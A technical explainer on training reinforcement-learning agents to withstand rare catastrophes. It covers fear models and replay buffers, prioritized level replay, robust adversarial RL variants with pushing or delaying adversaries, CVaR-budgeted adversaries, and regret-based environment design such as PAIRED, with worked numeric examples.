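A buffer that holds only recent experience eventually loses its records of catastrophes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) points out that further updates then stop discouraging the agent from returning to those states, and that a larger penalty does not help. The paper proposes a *fear model*, a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. The predicted risk acts as a penalty in the agent's training. The program stores safe and dangerous states separately and never deletes the dangerous ones, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. In simple test environments, the agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely.

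Later methods use a similar division. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) splits the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and oversamples the unsafe part. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) draws every batch from the two parts in a fixed ratio. According to the paper, safe records would otherwise crowd out unsafe ones as the agent improves, and the network that predicts danger would start to miss failures it used to recognize.

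A fixed ratio distorts the predicted probabilities. If half of each batch is unsafe but only one state in 1,000 is unsafe in practice, a network fitted to those batches would assign a 50% risk to a state whose features don't indicate whether it is safe, when the true figure is 0.1%. This error may be acceptable in an alarm, but not in an estimate of how often the robot will fall. If there are only a few unsafe records to draw from, the network may also memorize them.

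Near misses are usually more common than failures, and they also show how the agent escaped danger. In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021), the program stores every action that brought the agent from above a danger threshold to below it in one step. When the agent reaches a similar dangerous state, the program searches these records for the best recovery.

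Biasing replay can also be a deliberate way to change the objective. *Replay For Safety* (2021) tested this on a grid where certain moves gain 100 points with probability 60% and lose 100 with probability 40%. Those moves gain 20 points on average, and ordinary value learning took the path that used them. With a replay scheme that oversampled some stored experiences without correcting for it, the agent chose a safer path with a slightly lower expected return. If losses made up half of the replayed outcomes, for instance, the risky moves would appear to gain nothing on average.

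### Running whole scenarios again

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, store a scenario's identifier, such as its random seed, so that the current agent can face the scenario again. The simulator only needs to be able to reproduce a scenario from its identifier. Unlike a replay buffer of transitions, this works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, including policy gradient methods that discard their episodes after each update. The method has four parts:

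1. After each episode, score the scenario by the average size of the agent's value errors, (1/T) Σ |V̂ₜ − Vₜ|. Here Vₜ is the value the agent predicted at step t, V̂ₜ is the value estimated from what then happened, and T is the number of steps.
2. Rank the scores from highest to lowest and give each scenario a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). A low "temperature" β concentrates replay on the top of the list.
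3. Mix these probabilities with a second set, proportional to the number of episodes since each scenario last ran. This *staleness* term has weight ρ and the scores have weight 1 − ρ. It brings back scenarios whose scores describe an older agent.
4. Before the next episode, decide at random whether to draw a new scenario or replay one from the mixture. With a limited set of training scenarios, Jiang and colleagues set the probability of replay to the share already seen.

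They trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels. The average return was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 games. Using only scores or only staleness did not improve returns. The experiment provides little evidence about rare failures because it measured average return and drew the test levels from the same generators as the training levels.

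Jiang and colleagues explain the score by arguing that value errors are largest at the edge of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its predictions are often wrong. If the agent always fails, it learns to predict failure and the error shrinks. The low score then keeps the program from using episodes on gusts that no robot could survive. But once the robot has learned to expect a fall, a gust that it could survive but never has would also get a low score.

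### A buffer of ten scenarios

Suppose the buffer holds nine ordinary scenarios and one in which a gust sometimes topples the robot, and every episode is a replay. Let ρ be 0.1, and for simplicity let all ten be equally stale, so that staleness alone gives each a 1% share. The gust's share of training then depends on its rank:

| Robot's performance in the gust | Rank of its score | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 1 |
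|---|---|---|---|
| Falls often, unpredictably | 1 | 91% | 32% |
| Falls occasionally | 2 | 1.1% | 16% |
| Rarely falls | 5 | 1.0% | 7% |
| Stays up, as predicted | 10 | 1.0% | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 for the video games. At that temperature, nearly all score-based replay goes to a single scenario. The gust is rarely replayed for its score once another scenario scores slightly higher, even if the robot still sometimes falls. The higher temperature reduces practice on the gust more gradually, but it also spends more episodes on scenarios the robot has already mastered.

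Even at a 1% share, the robot meets the gust 10,000 times as often as it would at the nominal rate of one in a million. The occasional reruns also show whether a later change to the policy makes the robot fall again. If it does, the rerun produces a large error and the gust returns to the top of the list.

### Training only on replayed scenarios

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, stopped updating the policy on newly drawn scenarios. The agent still runs in each new scenario, but the program uses that episode only to compute a score, and the policy learns only from replays. They also changed the score from value error to an estimate of regret.

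The reason for discarding this training data comes from game theory. They model training as a game between the agent, a curator that replays the scenarios with the highest regret, and a generator that draws at random. Let p be the share of the agent's training that comes from the curator, and let returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret is within

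2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

If returns range from 0 to 100 and 95% of training comes from replays, the agent is within 10 points of the best possible guarantee. At 50%, the bound is 100 points, which is the entire range, so it guarantees nothing. If the agent learns only from replays, the gap is zero, no matter how many new scenarios the program draws and scores.

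Random draws weaken the guarantee because they reward the agent for doing well in the many ordinary scenarios. In the earlier example of two gaits, the sturdy gait's largest regret is 2 points (98 against 100 in calm air), and the fast gait's is 10,098 (−10,000 against 98 in a gust). Worst-case regret therefore favors the sturdy gait no matter how rare gusts are, but enough random episodes would favor the fast one.

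The guarantee applies only at equilibrium, and Jiang, Dennis and colleagues do not prove that training reaches one. It also assumes that the curator can choose any scenario and has access to its regret. In practice, the buffer contains only scenarios the generator has produced, and the researchers stress that the method depends completely on the quality of those scenarios.

The change still helped in practice. In a car racing game, they trained agents on randomly generated tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The robust variant averaged a return of 534, against 408 for ordinary level replay and 341 for domain randomization, although it learned from only half of its episodes. On many tracks its worst result in ten attempts was also better. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) also found regret-based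 methods more robust than domain randomization when the scenarios that exposed a wrongly learned goal were rare, though not in every case.

### Forgetting and unreliable scores

When the supply of scenarios is unlimited, the buffer has to drop some. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, a fixed-size buffer that keeps high-scoring scenarios and discards the rest. In Jiang, Dennis and colleagues' version, the program finds the stored scenario with the lowest replay probability and replaces it if the new one has a higher score. A gust that the robot has mastered is an obvious candidate for removal. After that, the robot will meet it only about once in a million new draws, and could lose the skill long before then.

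Staleness offers less protection in a large buffer. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used 4,000 scenarios, ρ = 0.3 and replay in half of all episodes in their maze experiments. With these settings, staleness would bring a given scenario back about once every 27,000 episodes. Engineers could reserve part of the buffer for scenarios that once caused a failure, as the fear model does for dangerous states.

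Scores based on one episode are also noisy. After a lucky run, the gust can get a low score and be rarely replayed until staleness brings it back. If the outcome depends on chance the agent cannot predict, the error stays large and the scenario can stay at the top rank indefinitely. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that scoring by value error can favor policies with highly variable returns, which is one reason they switched to regret.

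The scores depend on the agent's own value predictions, so if those predictions become less accurate, they can affect the choice of later training scenarios. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied this feedback in Kinetix, a simulator that generates varied physics puzzles. After two billion steps, agents trained with level replay earned higher returns than those trained with domain randomization, but their value predictions ranked outcomes less accurately and their networks represented different situations more similarly.

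The mismatch was clearest in the most complex puzzles, where level replay kept giving high priority to scenarios the agent seldom solved. These scenarios had low *learnability*, which Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured as s(1 − s), where s is the agent's probability of solving the scenario. Learnability is zero if the agent always or never succeeds.

They then kept the replay rule the same and changed how the agent learned. *Weight clipping* limits the size of the network's parameters, and *categorical value prediction* has the network choose among ranges of values instead of estimating a single number. Together, these changes raised returns and the share of puzzles solved. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended training on the simplest puzzles to five billion steps, the unmodified agent's returns declined, while the modified agent's kept rising.

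Another test examined forgetting. Agents trained on small puzzles, then medium ones, then small ones again, and kept their replay buffer throughout. After returning to small puzzles, the unmodified agent lost much of its improvement on medium ones. The modified agent used the same replay rule but retained more, so keeping a buffer was not enough on its own to preserve the skill.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim that replay causes the decline, and their changes also helped agents trained with domain randomization. They used one simulator and one learning algorithm, and did not measure rare failures. Even so, their results suggest that engineers should check whether the agent is still learning from the scenarios that replay selects.

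### Hazards that never entered the buffer

Replay gives the agent more practice on a hazard only after the agent has met it once, so it cannot help with an excluded hazard, which never enters the buffer. With the maze settings, a gust at the top of the list would take up about 61% of replays, so one chance encounter could lead to roughly 300 practice runs within 1,000 episodes. But replay makes the first encounter less likely, because replayed episodes take the place of new draws. If half of 100,000 episodes are replays, only 50,000 are new draws, and the chance of meeting a one-in-a-million gust falls from 9.5% to 4.9%.

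Even when a hazard is in the buffer, replay repeats only one case of it. The same seed produces the same gust at the same moment, but if the policy has changed, the robot may be in a safer posture by then. Like some of Uesato and colleagues' agents, the robot can pass that test and still fail in a similar case, such as when the gust comes a second later.

Engineers can add hazardous transitions to a buffer before training starts. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) did this for a simulated car that had to avoid traps, using 1,000 records marked safe or unsafe depending on whether the car was in a trap. The records lowered the failure rate during training for every method compared. They could include traps the agent had not yet entered because somebody already knew where the traps were.

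## Adversaries that disturb the agent at every step

Replay can repeat a gust only after the robot has encountered one. A second learning program can create gusts by pushing the robot as it walks and learning which pushes do the most harm. Adaptive stress testing uses such a program to find failures in a finished system. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL), the robot's own program learns too. The *protagonist* is the agent that engineers want to use, and the *adversary* learns to make it fail.

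Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the method for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They reasoned that many differences between a simulator and the real world act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force opposing the foot's motion. A robot that can withstand well-chosen forces might therefore cope with changes nobody listed in advance, whereas EPOpt requires a list of parameters to vary.

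### How RARL works

At each step, both learners observe the state sₜ. The protagonist chooses motor commands aₜ, the adversary chooses forces dₜ, and the simulator computes what happens. If the protagonist's reward is r, the adversary's is −r, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. The goal is to find

max over μ of min over ν of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ) ],

where μ is the protagonist's policy and ν is the adversary's. Exact methods for solving such games become impractical when there are many possible actions, so RARL approximates the solution by alternating:

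1. Start with random policies for both learners.
2. Hold the adversary's policy fixed, run episodes, and update the protagonist several times.
3. Hold the protagonist's policy fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary several times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The designers choose where the adversary can apply force and how much. The force limit has the same role as α in CVaR. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, and raising the limit shifts training toward worse outcomes. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task, and the protagonist learns nothing.

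The ordinary simulator applied no outside forces, so these pushes added hazards that training would otherwise have lacked. The adversary could apply only the kinds of push its designers allowed. In the hopper task, for example, it could push on the foot but not the torso.

### Results with and without disturbances

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, and compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. The best policies had these average returns when nothing disturbed them:

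| Simulated body | Where the adversary pushed | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Center of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Center of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL improved the score of the best half-cheetah policy by about 7% and the best walker policy by 8%, while the best swimmer and hopper policies scored about 1% lower. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL did better on every task except the pendulum, which both methods mastered. For the hopper, then, the main benefit was that more training runs produced a good policy.

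Pinto and colleagues tested the policies under disturbance by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept higher returns. This test somewhat favors RARL, because the new adversaries resembled those its policies had trained against.

Another test changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, which had stayed fixed in training. RARL policies lost less return than ordinary ones when either changed, and for the hopper and half-cheetah they also did better in most combinations of the two. One possible reason is that the adversary counteracted gravity and reduced friction when the hopper's foot was on the ground, so the hopper got practice on something like a slippery floor.

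The ordinary policies trained with no disturbances at all, so these results do not show whether learned pushes work better than random ones.

### Why a low average need not mean a fall

Suppose the adversary can either drag on the robot's feet or try to trip it. Dragging lowers the return from 100 to 60 in every episode. Tripping works in 2% of episodes and otherwise has no effect. If the return is −1,000 when the robot falls, tripping lowers the average only to 78. An adversary that minimizes average return will therefore learn to drag, and the robot will get no practice at recovering from a trip.

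Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, criticized RARL on these grounds and added a measure of risk to both learners' objectives. Each learner has ten value estimates, trained on different random selections of its experience. Instead of choosing actions by estimated value Q alone, the learners use

- protagonist: Q(s, a) − λ · Var[Qᵢ(s, a)],
- adversary: Q(s, a) + λ · Var[Qᵢ(s, a)],

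where the variance is taken over the ten estimates and λ is 0.1. If one action has an average estimate of 5.5 with a variance of 9, and another has an average of 5.0 with no variance, the protagonist scores them at 4.6 and 5.0 and takes the second. The adversary looks for actions on which its own estimates disagree.

This variance is an imperfect measure of risk because it reflects how much the estimates disagree, not how much actual outcomes vary. If all ten estimates correctly reflected a 2% chance of a crash, they would agree and the variance would be zero.

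Pan and colleagues also penalized crashes heavily. Their agent drove a simulated race car, earning small rewards for progress and losing 2.5 points whenever the car was damaged or stuck. A heavy penalty can change what an adversary does even without the variance term. In the tripping example, changing the return of a fall to −10,000 would lower the average return to −102 and make tripping the better attack.

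The two learners took turns controlling the car, with the protagonist driving for ten steps and the adversary for one. The adversary joined only after 550,000 training steps, because a protagonist that faced it from the start could not earn any reward. The researchers then measured the average best crash penalty per episode under three conditions:

| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Learned adversary |
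|---|---|---|---|
| One value estimate, no disturbance | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten estimates, no disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten estimates, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Same, with the risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten estimates, learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Same, with the risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A score of −0.1 means one penalty every 25 episodes, and a score of −4.0 means 1.6 penalties per episode. There may be fewer crashes than penalties, because a car that stays stuck may incur the penalty more than once.

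Pan and colleagues also tested random disturbances, which Pinto and colleagues' experiment did not include. Without the risk term, the penalty under attack was 2.1 after training with random actions and 1.0 after training against a learned adversary. Pan and colleagues explain that a crash usually takes several deliberate actions in the same direction, a pattern that random actions seldom produce. Adding the risk term cut the penalty under attack to 0.1 for the car trained against the adversary, but made almost no difference for the car trained with random actions. The car used only the average of its ten estimates in testing, so the risk term must have helped by changing the training. The evidence comes from a single race track.

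### An adversary with a CVaR budget

RARL's force limit is only informally connected to CVaR, because nobody can convert a force into a value of α. The connection becomes exact if the adversary multiplies transition probabilities instead of applying forces, as the opponent does in Chow and colleagues' proof.

To see why, suppose that all the randomness in an episode comes from the environment. Let P(τ) be the probability of a path τ, δₜ the adversary's factor at step t, and η the cap on the product of the factors, called the *budget*. Under attack, the path's probability becomes

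P(τ) · δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T = P(τ) · ξ(τ),

where ξ(τ) is the product of the factors. The new probabilities must sum to one, and ξ(τ) can be at most η. These are the constraints in the dual form of CVaR with 1/α = η, so no adversary with this budget can push the expected return below the CVaR.

The adversary can also reach the CVaR. Take the ξ that gives the minimum in the dual form, and set each factor to

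δₜ = E[ξ | path up to step t + 1] / E[ξ | path up to step t].

These factors average to one at each step, so the altered probabilities are valid. Multiplying the factors along a path cancels everything except the last numerator, ξ(τ), and the first denominator, which is the average of ξ over all paths and therefore equals one. The adversary thus reweights each path by ξ(τ), exactly as in the definition of CVaR.

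For example, suppose an episode has two steps, each with a 10% chance of a gust, and the robot falls only if both occur, so it falls in 1% of episodes. With a budget of 100, the adversary can multiply the probability of each gust by 10 and make the fall certain, which matches CVaR at 1%. With a budget of 25, it can multiply the first gust's probability by 2.5 and the second's by 10. The robot then falls 25% of the time, which is the share of falls among its worst 4% of episodes.

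Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) turned this result into a training method, ACReL, in which the adversary also learns. After each step, the program divides the adversary's remaining budget by the factor the adversary applied to the probability of the state that occurred. If the adversary made that state three times as likely, a third of its budget remains. If it made the state less likely and the state occurred anyway, the budget grows. At equilibrium, the agent has the best achievable CVaR at α = 1/η. An agent whose return against its worst adversary is within ε of the equilibrium value has a CVaR within ε of the best, so an approximate solution is also useful.

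In a test of ACReL, the agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping in lava. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for stepping in lava and 0.035 for each step. It moved at random 10% of the time, so the shortest route, which ran beside the lava, was dangerous. Budgets of 1, 25 and 100 corresponded to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. Agents trained with larger budgets stayed farther from the lava. At α = 0.04, ACReL agents came closer to the best policy than agents trained with an established CVaR method. At the other two levels, both methods produced agents that were slightly too cautious. Some runs of each method still ended with poor policies after five million steps.

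The adversary used much of its budget at the start, when the agent was close to the lava. With a larger budget, it also made random moves less likely in places where they could do little harm. This recovered some budget for later, when the agent neared the goal and the lava again.

A budget for the whole episode restrains the adversary much more than a limit on each step. If every factor could reach 1.01, the product over 1,000 steps could reach about 21,000, equivalent to a CVaR at about 0.005%. RARL also limits force at each step, so its adversary can push at full strength throughout the episode.

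ACReL's exact link to CVaR has two drawbacks. Engineers need access to the simulator's transition probabilities. Unlike RARL, ACReL and other CVaR methods also cannot train the agent on hazards that the simulator excludes.

### Updates that never settle

RARL's alternating updates may fail to find a solution even in very simple problems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 result by Zhang, Hu and Başar that RARL can be unstable in linear-quadratic control. In these problems the next state is a linear function of the current state and actions, and the cost is quadratic, which makes them among the easiest in control theory.

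An even simpler game shows how such trouble can arise. Let x be how far the robot leans and y the strength of the wind, both of which can be positive or negative, and let the return be x · y. The robot does better when x and y have the same sign, and the adversary does better when their signs differ. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both learners follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per round and is 145 times as large after 1,000 rounds. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium and return to about where they started every 63 rounds.

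*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The protagonist commits first, so its update includes an extra term for how the adversary would change its policy in response. In the leaning game, this term changes the protagonist's gradient from y to y − x/λ, where λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. With λ = 1, the two learners move about 5% closer to the equilibrium each round instead of circling it.

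Huang and colleagues tested this update on the Lunar Lander game with an adversary that delayed the engine commands by up to ten steps. Training was more stable than with two standard update rules, and performance varied less. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the extra term uses second derivatives for every pair of parameters. A network the size of Pinto and colleagues' hopper policy has about 5,100 parameters, or about 26 million pairs.

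### An adversary too strong to learn from

The protagonist can learn very little even when a zero-sum game is stable. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively a car already there drove. After about 20 rounds of training, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane every time. The protagonist could only drive to the end of the ramp and crash, and its reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training.

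Their solution was to reward the adversary for scenarios that a better driver could handle. They trained a third agent, the *oracle*, to do as well as possible against the current adversary, and changed the adversary's objective to

w · (−protagonist's return) + (1 − w) · (oracle's return).

With w = 1, this is the zero-sum game, and with w = 0.5 it is half the protagonist's regret. Suppose the protagonist's return is −10 whether the other car blocks the lane or merely drives aggressively, while the oracle's return is −10 when the car blocks the lane and 5 when it drives aggressively. At w = 0.5, the adversary gets 0 for blocking and 7.5 for driving aggressively.

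With this objective, the protagonist learned to merge and then move immediately to the far lane, out of the other car's way. It was much more robust to different levels of aggressiveness than cars trained with a zero-sum adversary or no adversary. On Lunar Lander, weights of 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. Weights of 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious, and a weight of 0 left it vulnerable to delays.

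Reddi and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but make the adversary play badly at first. In their method, QARL, the adversary's probability of choosing a push d in state s is proportional to

exp(−J(s, d) / τ),

where J is the protagonist's expected return after the push and τ is a *temperature*. Suppose one push would leave the robot with a return of 60 and another with 100. At τ = 1,000, the adversary picks the more harmful push 51% of the time, at τ = 40 it does so 73% of the time, and at τ = 4 almost always. The program lowers the temperature as far as it can while keeping the protagonist's return above a set threshold, so the adversary becomes more competent as the protagonist improves.

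They compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control problems, using forces strong enough to make training difficult. The table gives changes relative to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, without an adversary:

| Training | Return against a newly trained adversary | Return under changed conditions such as mass and friction |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Gradually increasing force limit | −14.7% | −3.3% |
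| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The RARL agents handled changed conditions better than agents that had never faced an adversary, but they did worse against a new adversary, even though they had trained against one. This contrasts with Pinto and colleagues' results, possibly because the forces were stronger. Gradually raising the force limit based on the protagonist's progress did not solve the problem.

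In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of it. RARL failed to find a working policy. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and move with the others, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training.

A simpler precaution is to introduce the adversary only after training has begun, as Pan and colleagues did. This gives the protagonist time to learn basic skills, but the adversary could still later find an attack that no policy could survive.

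### Overfitting to one adversary

A protagonist can also learn to beat one particular adversary and remain vulnerable to others. If the adversary always pushes from the left, the robot can learn to lean left all the time. A push from the right will then topple it more easily.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty road while an adversary could alter its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. In the zero-sum game, the adversary learned to apply the largest disturbance consistently. The car overfitted to that disturbance and handled others poorly.

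One of the two changes they tried gave the adversary 3 points per step for keeping the acceleration disturbance below its limit, and another 3 for doing the same with steering. A full-strength steering disturbance was therefore worthwhile only if it lowered the car's return by more than 3 points. Weak disturbances are enough to disrupt an untrained car's driving, so the adversary had a reason to start with them and use stronger ones as the car improved.

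The other change was *neural fictitious self-play*, in which each learner trains against the average of its opponent's past behavior instead of the latest version. If the adversary has pushed from the left in some rounds and from the right in others, its average policy includes both, so the car keeps practicing against both.

Ma and colleagues ran each finished policy 500 times per test. With both changes, the car had no collisions under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Zero collisions in 500 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 0.6%. When they gave the car slower steering or a different distance between its axles, most of the adversarial methods were no safer than ordinary training, and several were less safe. Only both changes together improved safety, and they slightly reduced driving performance.

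Another remedy is to train several adversaries at once. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky and colleagues argue that new adversaries can easily exploit a policy trained against only one, so they train the policy against randomly drawn members of a population. If only one of five adversaries pushes from the right, the robot would still meet that push in a fifth of its episodes. This works only if the adversaries learn different attacks.

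### Disturbances that build up over time

Limits on the disturbance at each step do not account for how disturbances combine over successive steps. A small sensor error that keeps growing in the same direction can lead a robot farther off course than larger errors that cancel out. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to resist such *temporally coupled* attacks on their observations. The agents maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit.

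If pₜ is the error that the attacker adds to the observation at step t, the attack has to satisfy

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ, with ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + κ‖pₜ₋₁‖,

where κ is a constant between zero and one. The error can change only gradually, but the permitted change grows as the error does. Suppose the first change can be at most 0.01, κ is 0.1, and the attacker always pushes the reading in the same direction. After ten steps the reading is off by 0.36, compared with 0.10 if the permitted change had stayed at 0.01. A separate bound limits the total error.

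Xu, Yao and colleagues compute bounds on how altered observations could change the agent's actions, as Advis does, rather than train an attacker. They then train a network to estimate the safety cost if the agent always took the most costly action within those bounds, and require this estimate to stay below the limit. Two further terms in the objective make the agent's rewards less correlated over time and harder to predict, so an attacker would learn less from watching them.

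They report that in four tasks the method reduced safety costs under attack by a factor of up to 190.77 and increased reward by a factor of up to 1.34. Both figures are best cases, and a ratio of costs can be large just because the lower cost is close to zero. The attacks affect only what the agent observes, so the training does not cover pushes that move the robot.

### Easing off near a fall

An adversary that keeps attacking a robot already close to falling will mostly produce falls, from which the robot may learn little about walking. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, therefore change the adversary's reward to

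−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failure. R(s) is a weighted sum of the amounts by which quantities such as torso height and speed cross set safety thresholds. If the threshold for torso height is 1 meter, the torso has dropped to 0.7 meters, and the weight is 2, the adversary loses 0.6 points at that step. It therefore has less reason to keep the robot in danger, but can still push hard when the robot is stable.

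This is nearly the opposite of Pan and colleagues' approach, which rewards the adversary for seeking risk. Wu and colleagues tested adversaries that eased off in dangerous states and adversaries that attacked harder in them, using a simulated running task with five runs each. Those that eased off led to higher and more consistent returns than adversaries that did not adjust to danger, while those that attacked harder made training unstable. The comparison does not settle which kind of adversary better prevents rare falls, because return measures how well the robot runs, and a robot whose adversary eases off may get less practice at recovering from a bad stumble.

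Their method, RACER, also changes how the learners estimate value. Soft actor-critic trains two value estimates and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high. Wu and colleagues found that an adversary makes the two estimates disagree more, so the lower one can become much too low. If the estimates are 100 and 60, for example, training uses 60, which is 20 below their average. RACER adds a penalty proportional to

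(q₀ − q₁)² / (4S),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates and S is the average size of the estimates, which keeps the penalty comparable between tasks. The penalty reduces large disagreements without forcing the estimates to be equal. Pan and colleagues used disagreement between value estimates as a sign of danger, so a method that suppresses it may also make that warning less useful.

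## Adversaries that design whole environments

A program that controls the layout around a walking robot can create hazards that an adversary limited to pushing the robot cannot, such as a dead end, a staircase or a gap in the floor. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem of automatically designing training environments *unsupervised environment design*. Engineers provide a simulator that has free parameters, such as obstacle positions, and a designer program chooses their values to suit the current agent.

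### Why low returns are the wrong reward

Suppose the designer can choose between two mazes. In the first, walls surround the goal, so no agent can earn any reward. In the second, the best possible return is 1, and the agent currently earns 0.2.

| Maze | Agent's return | Best possible return | Designer's reward for a low return | Designer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
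| Solvable | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A designer rewarded for the agent's low return picks a walled-in maze, where the agent can learn nothing. Rewarding the designer for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, leads it to pick a solvable maze instead. Once the agent earns 0.9 out of a possible 1 there, the regret is only 0.1, and the designer can earn more by building a different maze.

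### PAIRED

The best possible return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the *antagonist*. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer builds a scenario. In the maze experiments, it places the agent, the goal and then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
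4. The program updates the designer and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The designer gains nothing from a maze that neither agent can solve. When only the antagonist solves the maze, the designer gains more from an easy maze than from a hard one. An agent that reaches the goal after M of T permitted steps earns 1 − 0.9 · M/T. With 250 steps permitted, the designer therefore earns 0.91 from a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps and 0.55 from one that takes 125. As a result, the designer tends to start with simple mazes and build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

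The estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents always fall in a certain gust, the estimated regret is zero even if a better policy could stay upright.

### What minimax regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's protagonist has the lowest achievable worst-case regret if the three learners have reached a Nash equilibrium and the designer and antagonist are playing their best joint response to the protagonist. Training may never satisfy both conditions. At an equilibrium without that coordination, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

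Their other theorem explains why low worst-case regret is desirable. Suppose every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that returns vary less within each group than the gap between the groups. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any policy with the lowest worst-case regret does too. In one of their examples, returns of 75 or more count as successes, and there are five scenarios and six policies:

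| Policy | Returns | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 75 in all five | 75 | 25 |
| Each of the other five | 100 in four, 0 in one | 80 | 100 |

Each of the other five policies fails in a different scenario. Maximizing the average return under equal probabilities selects one of these five, while minimizing the largest regret selects the steady policy. Maximizing the worst return would also select the steady policy here, but this rule can choose badly in other cases. If one policy returns 0 in both of two scenarios and another returns 100 and −1, the rule selects the first policy, which never succeeds.

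As with regret-based replay, this guarantee holds however rare a hazard is. It also covers a gust that the nominal distribution excludes, if the designer can produce it.

However, the maze reward does not meet the theorem's condition. Successes can return anything from 0.1 to nearly 1, and failures return 0. Failing a long maze with a best possible return of 0.3 gives a regret of only 0.3, which is less than the regret for solving a short maze very slowly. The reward has to separate failure from slow success much more clearly for the guarantee to cover every survivable hazard.

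### The 2020 experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed to be difficult. Each result comes from ten trials for each of five training runs:

| Training mazes | "Labyrinth" solved | "Maze" solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built to minimize return | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Random placement rarely produces long walls, and the designer trained to minimize the agent's return was not rewarded for keeping its mazes solvable. Only PAIRED produced mazes that required increasingly long routes as training went on.

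In another PAIRED experiment, the designer added torques to the hopper's joints. The torque limit rose from 10% to 100% of the hopper's own strength over 300 training iterations. Once the limit reached 100%, the return-minimizing adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED's designer kept the task feasible.

The designer was hard to train. An alternative version chose the contents of each grid square in turn. The longest routes its protagonists learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version that placed one object at a time. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained designer of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, which give no regret signal to learn from.

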